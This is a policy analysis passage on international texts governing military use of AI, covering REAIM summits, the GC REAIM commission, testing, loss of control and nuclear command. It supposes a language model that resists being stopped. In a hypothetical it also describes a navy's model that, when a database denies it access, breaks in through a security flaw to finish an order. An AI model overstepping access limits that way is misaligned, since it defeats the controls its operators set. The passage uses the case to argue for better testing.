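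The REAIM texts are weaker. In The Hague, governments noted that adopting AI "without sufficient research, testing and assurance" might cause harm, but in the same sentence warned that adopting it too slowly might put an army at a disadvantage. In Seoul they promised only to discuss testing protocols. In A Coruña they gave more detail, proposing for example that armies certify systems against requirements that match the risk, but promised only to "promote" such testing.

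GC REAIM recommends "pre-deployment evaluations" for legal, ethical and operational risks. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but the commissioners think these reviews may no longer be enough, because companies now do so much of the development. They want governments to require suppliers, as a condition of the contract, to show early on how they have reduced the risks.

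The commissioners also discuss model cards, the summaries of a model's performance and limitations that developers write for customers. They think an army cannot rely on these alone, because it also has to know how the model performs when an enemy tries to deceive it and whether the model could end up contributing to a decision to kill.

### Loss of control and nuclear weapons

In A Coruña, governments listed "loss of control" as a risk of military AI, along with miscalculation, bias and escalation. The same phrase was also used at Bletchley, but it may not mean the same thing. Delegates at Bletchley were worried about a model that acts against human intentions. In military talks, the phrase usually refers to commanders no longer deciding when their forces use violence, which can happen even when a drone works exactly as its designers intended.

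The governments in A Coruña probably had both meanings in mind, since they also mentioned superintelligence and "emergent behaviours". But they proposed nothing specific for a system that resists being stopped. The Political Declaration does include a relevant measure, the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks stress that it applies to all military AI, not only weapons. Their example is a space rocket's automatic self-destruct system, which can react faster than a person.

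An off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to press it. A language model working on several computer networks may go wrong without any sign as obvious as a rocket leaving its planned path.

The commissioners suggest that engineers limit a system in advance by setting boundaries it cannot cross, as they do for aircraft, or by designing it to refer morally difficult choices to a person. The commission also proposes a binding agreement to prevent incidents with military AI, inspired by a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. After several accidents in the 1960s, the two countries agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. A similar agreement could work for drones near a border, because each side can see the other's drones, but it would be much harder to apply to a model on a classified server.

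Nuclear weapons receive the most attention in the Blueprint. In it, governments called for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. RSIS (2025) names this as one of the text's three most important points, along with legal reviews and rules for data.

The word "informing" makes the Blueprint's promise broader than the one Biden and Xi made two months later, which covered only the decision itself. If a general-purpose model summarised missile warnings for a president, the Blueprint would require people to stay involved in preparing that summary, while the Biden–Xi statement would require only that the president make the final choice.

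### Companies, model weights and dependence

None of these texts places a duty on companies. In The Hague, governments called on the private sector to "support and promote" responsible use, while allowing for trade secrets. In A Coruña, they invited companies to think early about how soldiers interact with AI, and said they would make their own industries more aware of REAIM's principles. Companies made much more specific promises at the Seoul AI summit.

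Part of the difficulty, according to GC REAIM, is that international law does not hold companies directly liable, so a government has to impose duties on them through national law or contracts. Some governments seem to want this, since their submissions to the UN list national regulation, including rules to make companies comply with international law, among the priorities for future talks.

One measure in the Political Declaration affects developers indirectly. Under it, states should ensure that the methods, data sources and documentation behind military AI are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". If a developer would not tell a defence ministry what data it used, the ministry would have to insist on access, buy a different model or ignore the measure.

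An army that depends on a developer's model faces problems besides secrecy. The developer might retire the version the army has tested, raise the price or object to a particular use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that even the largest customer can disagree with its supplier about terms, and a smaller country that relies on American models has less choice. Governments in The Hague recognised that AI development takes place "primarily in the civil domain", but concluded only that discussions should continue.

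Theft of model weights gets slightly more attention. The Blueprint recommends security measures to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, and in A Coruña governments promised to protect the confidentiality of data. That promise seems to be mainly about the information that goes into a model, since the governments went on to mention data poisoning, but it could also be read to cover weights, which are a file of numbers.

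At Seoul, companies promised to protect their own copies of their models. No comparable promise clearly covers a copy that an army keeps on its own servers, such as one adapted from a model that anyone can download. This may be the least worrying of the gaps, because armies already have strict rules for protecting secrets.

### What governments took from the commission

The commission made five core recommendations. It wanted states to base military AI on international law and ethics, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible, supported by training and testing. It also wanted a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent international dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS finds only the first two recommendations in the *Pathways to Action*. Governments also adopted the commission's slogan by calling for a "responsible by design" approach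 from the earliest planning stages.

Governments agreed to slightly more than that count suggests. They did not agree to a central network, but they promised to promote "regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs" and directories of contacts. These would serve some of the same purposes, particularly for developing countries.

RSIS considers it unsurprising that the nuclear recommendation disappeared, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. This explains why governments avoided a binding promise, but not fully why they left out the voluntary one from 2024, which, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, the United States had endorsed at a summit that Britain co-hosted. The drafters may have thought they did not need to repeat it, since they described the new text as building on the Blueprint.

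The commission wants agreement "at a legally binding level" but would also accept national policy declarations, which a later government can usually withdraw. When the commission presented its report at the UN, Michael Horowitz, one of the commissioners, called for a legally binding instrument, according to UNODA's account of the event, *Responsible by Design*.

RSIS points to cost as the reason for the other two omissions, since governments are wary of paying for new international bodies. But these two recommendations would also have connected the military track with the civilian one. The commissioners wanted the permanent dialogue to include regular contact with civilian AI governance. The expert network would have worked with the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue to pass on lessons from military AI. The commission also supported a second scientific panel, for military AI alone.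 In A Coruña, governments kept the advice on how each state should manage its own AI and dropped most of what would have linked the two tracks.

The commissioners were well placed to suggest such links. They included Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, and Zeng Yi, who co-led the World Internet Conference's plan for a UN platform. Members also took part in discussions around the Bletchley summit and attended the Paris summit.

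### Is technology-neutral wording enough?

Defenders of these texts can reply that the texts already cover every model. An army must obey the laws of war whether it uses a rifle or a chatbot, and GC REAIM notes that much of international law is technology-neutral. The American-drafted Political Declaration takes a similar approach. According to Steene and Jenks, its term "military AI capabilities" includes weapons, intelligence analysis, payroll and staff promotions. The declaration therefore applies to ChatGPT Mil, although its measures do not mention chatbots.

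Many governments told the UN secretary-general that they too would rather regulate how armies use AI than the technology itself. Technology-neutral wording also lasts longer. If diplomats had listed the leading models in early 2023, their list would have been out of date within months.

The reply is right about which systems the texts cover, but less convincing about what an army should do under them. General-purpose models can have abilities that the buyer never asked for. A language model that a navy buys to answer questions about ship repairs might be able to write a computer virus, which a classifier trained to recognise tanks cannot do, because programmers use the same language model to write code.

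Suppose the navy connects this model to its maintenance network and lets it order spare parts. When a database denies it access, the model finds a security flaw, breaks in and completes the order.

The navy could have followed the Political Declaration closely and still missed this danger. The declaration recommends that military AI have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested "within" those uses. Ship maintenance is one such use, so the navy's testers would ask the model about pumps and valves and would have little reason to check whether it could break into a database.

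Steene and Jenks recognise that a poorly defined use makes unintended functions more likely, so they propose defining the use clearly and designing the system for it. This works when engineers build a system for one purpose, but if a navy buys a finished model and restricts what staff may do with it, the model still has its other abilities.

Other measures would help somewhat. The navy could switch the model off once it noticed the break-in. Under the *Pathways to Action*, it should also consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" in its risk assessment, and a careful navy might then test for hacking. The commission proposes a database of AI capabilities and their known risks, which could warn the navy before it bought the model. The developer may have tested the model for hacking ability before releasing it, but governments have not promised to ask for the results.

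Neutral wording therefore allows defence ministries to look for unwanted abilities but gives careless ones little reason to. Governments could fix this without naming any product. They could promise that whenever a system has abilities beyond its approved use, they will test whether any are dangerous or obtain the developer's test results.

The Pentagon's practice is also hard to reconcile with the declaration. GenAI.mil offers staff several general-purpose models and largely lets them decide how to use the models. Officials could say that the defined use is office work, but that definition is so broad that testers would have little basis for deciding what to test.

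### Gaps and overlaps

The commission's priorities show how an army's use of a frontier model can be left out of both tracks. Commissioners ranked military activities by how much they differ from civilian work, how much harm a failure could do, how far they rely on machine learning, and how easily problems could spread. Command, intelligence, weapons and cyber operations ranked highest. Policy and personnel work ranked low, largely because armies do it much as civilians do.

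That ranking would make sense if civilian rules covered the same work, but the EU's AI Act excludes military uses of AI, and the UN's scientific panel may study only non-military AI. A language model that drafts policy papers for a defence ministry is therefore a low priority in the military track and excluded from the civilian one. The commissioners did recognise that AI used in policy work can have later effects, for example if a mistake in a paper leads a ministry to buy the wrong weapon.

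Dependence on a commercial developer is the clearest example of a risk that no forum has addressed. Hidden abilities are only partly addressed, because developers test for some of them but armies have not promised to use the results. Faults that affect both soldiers and civilians are another gap. The commission wanted an international repository of AI incidents, but in A Coruña governments recommended only that each state keep its own records and reporting procedures. If an army found a fault in a model that hospitals also used, it would have no agreed way to warn anyone outside the army.

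Governments can raise these risks in the UN talks on military AI, which have a broad agenda. The first round, in June 2026, dealt with many proposals and ended without consensus, so a new subject would have to compete for time.

The Seoul AI summit and the Seoul REAIM summit both dealt with other risks, such as AI that helps to make weapons of mass destruction. In May 2024, ministers at the AI summit described the danger as help for non-state actors. In September, governments at REAIM wrote of "state and non-state actors including terrorist groups". In this case, the participants at the military summit were more willing to discuss what governments might do, so the overlap is useful.

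Cyber operations also come up in both tracks. The AI summits discussed hackers who attack companies and public services, while governments at REAIM listed cyber operations among the military uses that deserve particular attention. A model that finds security flaws could help a criminal, a company's defenders and an army's cyber unit, but neither track has a text that deals with all three.

Human control of nuclear weapons has come up in even more forums, though not at the AI summits. Governments have enough places to discuss this risk, but they still lack a binding agreement.

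### REAIM's uncertain future

In February 2026, RSIS reported that the A Coruña summit had ended without any indication of whether there would be another. Kenya has since agreed to host one in April 2027. It co-hosted the 2024 summit in Seoul, its defence ministry commented on the commission's draft report, and it endorsed the *Pathways to Action*.

The commission wanted REAIM to meet every year. The gap between summits fell from 19 months to 17 over the first three, and will fall to 14 between A Coruña and Nairobi. Each summit still depends on a government volunteering to organise it.

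The purpose of the meetings is less clear. RSIS suggests that, after three texts, governments should focus on putting safeguards into practice. In A Coruña, governments asked future hosts to work with industry on turning principles into "practical recommendations and guidance". Kenya could start with general-purpose models, for instance by asking defence ministries and developers to write a shared procedure for testing what a model can do outside its approved use.

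The UN talks could also make REAIM less important. The secretary-general's report records a concern that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the work, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada notes that China prefers frameworks led by the UN. RSIS sees less rivalry, because the Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsored the UN resolutions to bring REAIM's ideas to more countries. The commission hoped that REAIM might eventually become part of the UN.

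Moving there would not solve the problem of American participation, since the United States voted against the resolution that set up the June talks.

REAIM has the same problem. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsements, but the United States and China are still missing. For frontier models, their absence matters more than the number of signatures because they are the two governments best able to make the leading developers follow an agreement. Even if the Nairobi summit produces a text that deals directly with frontier models, they may not endorse it.
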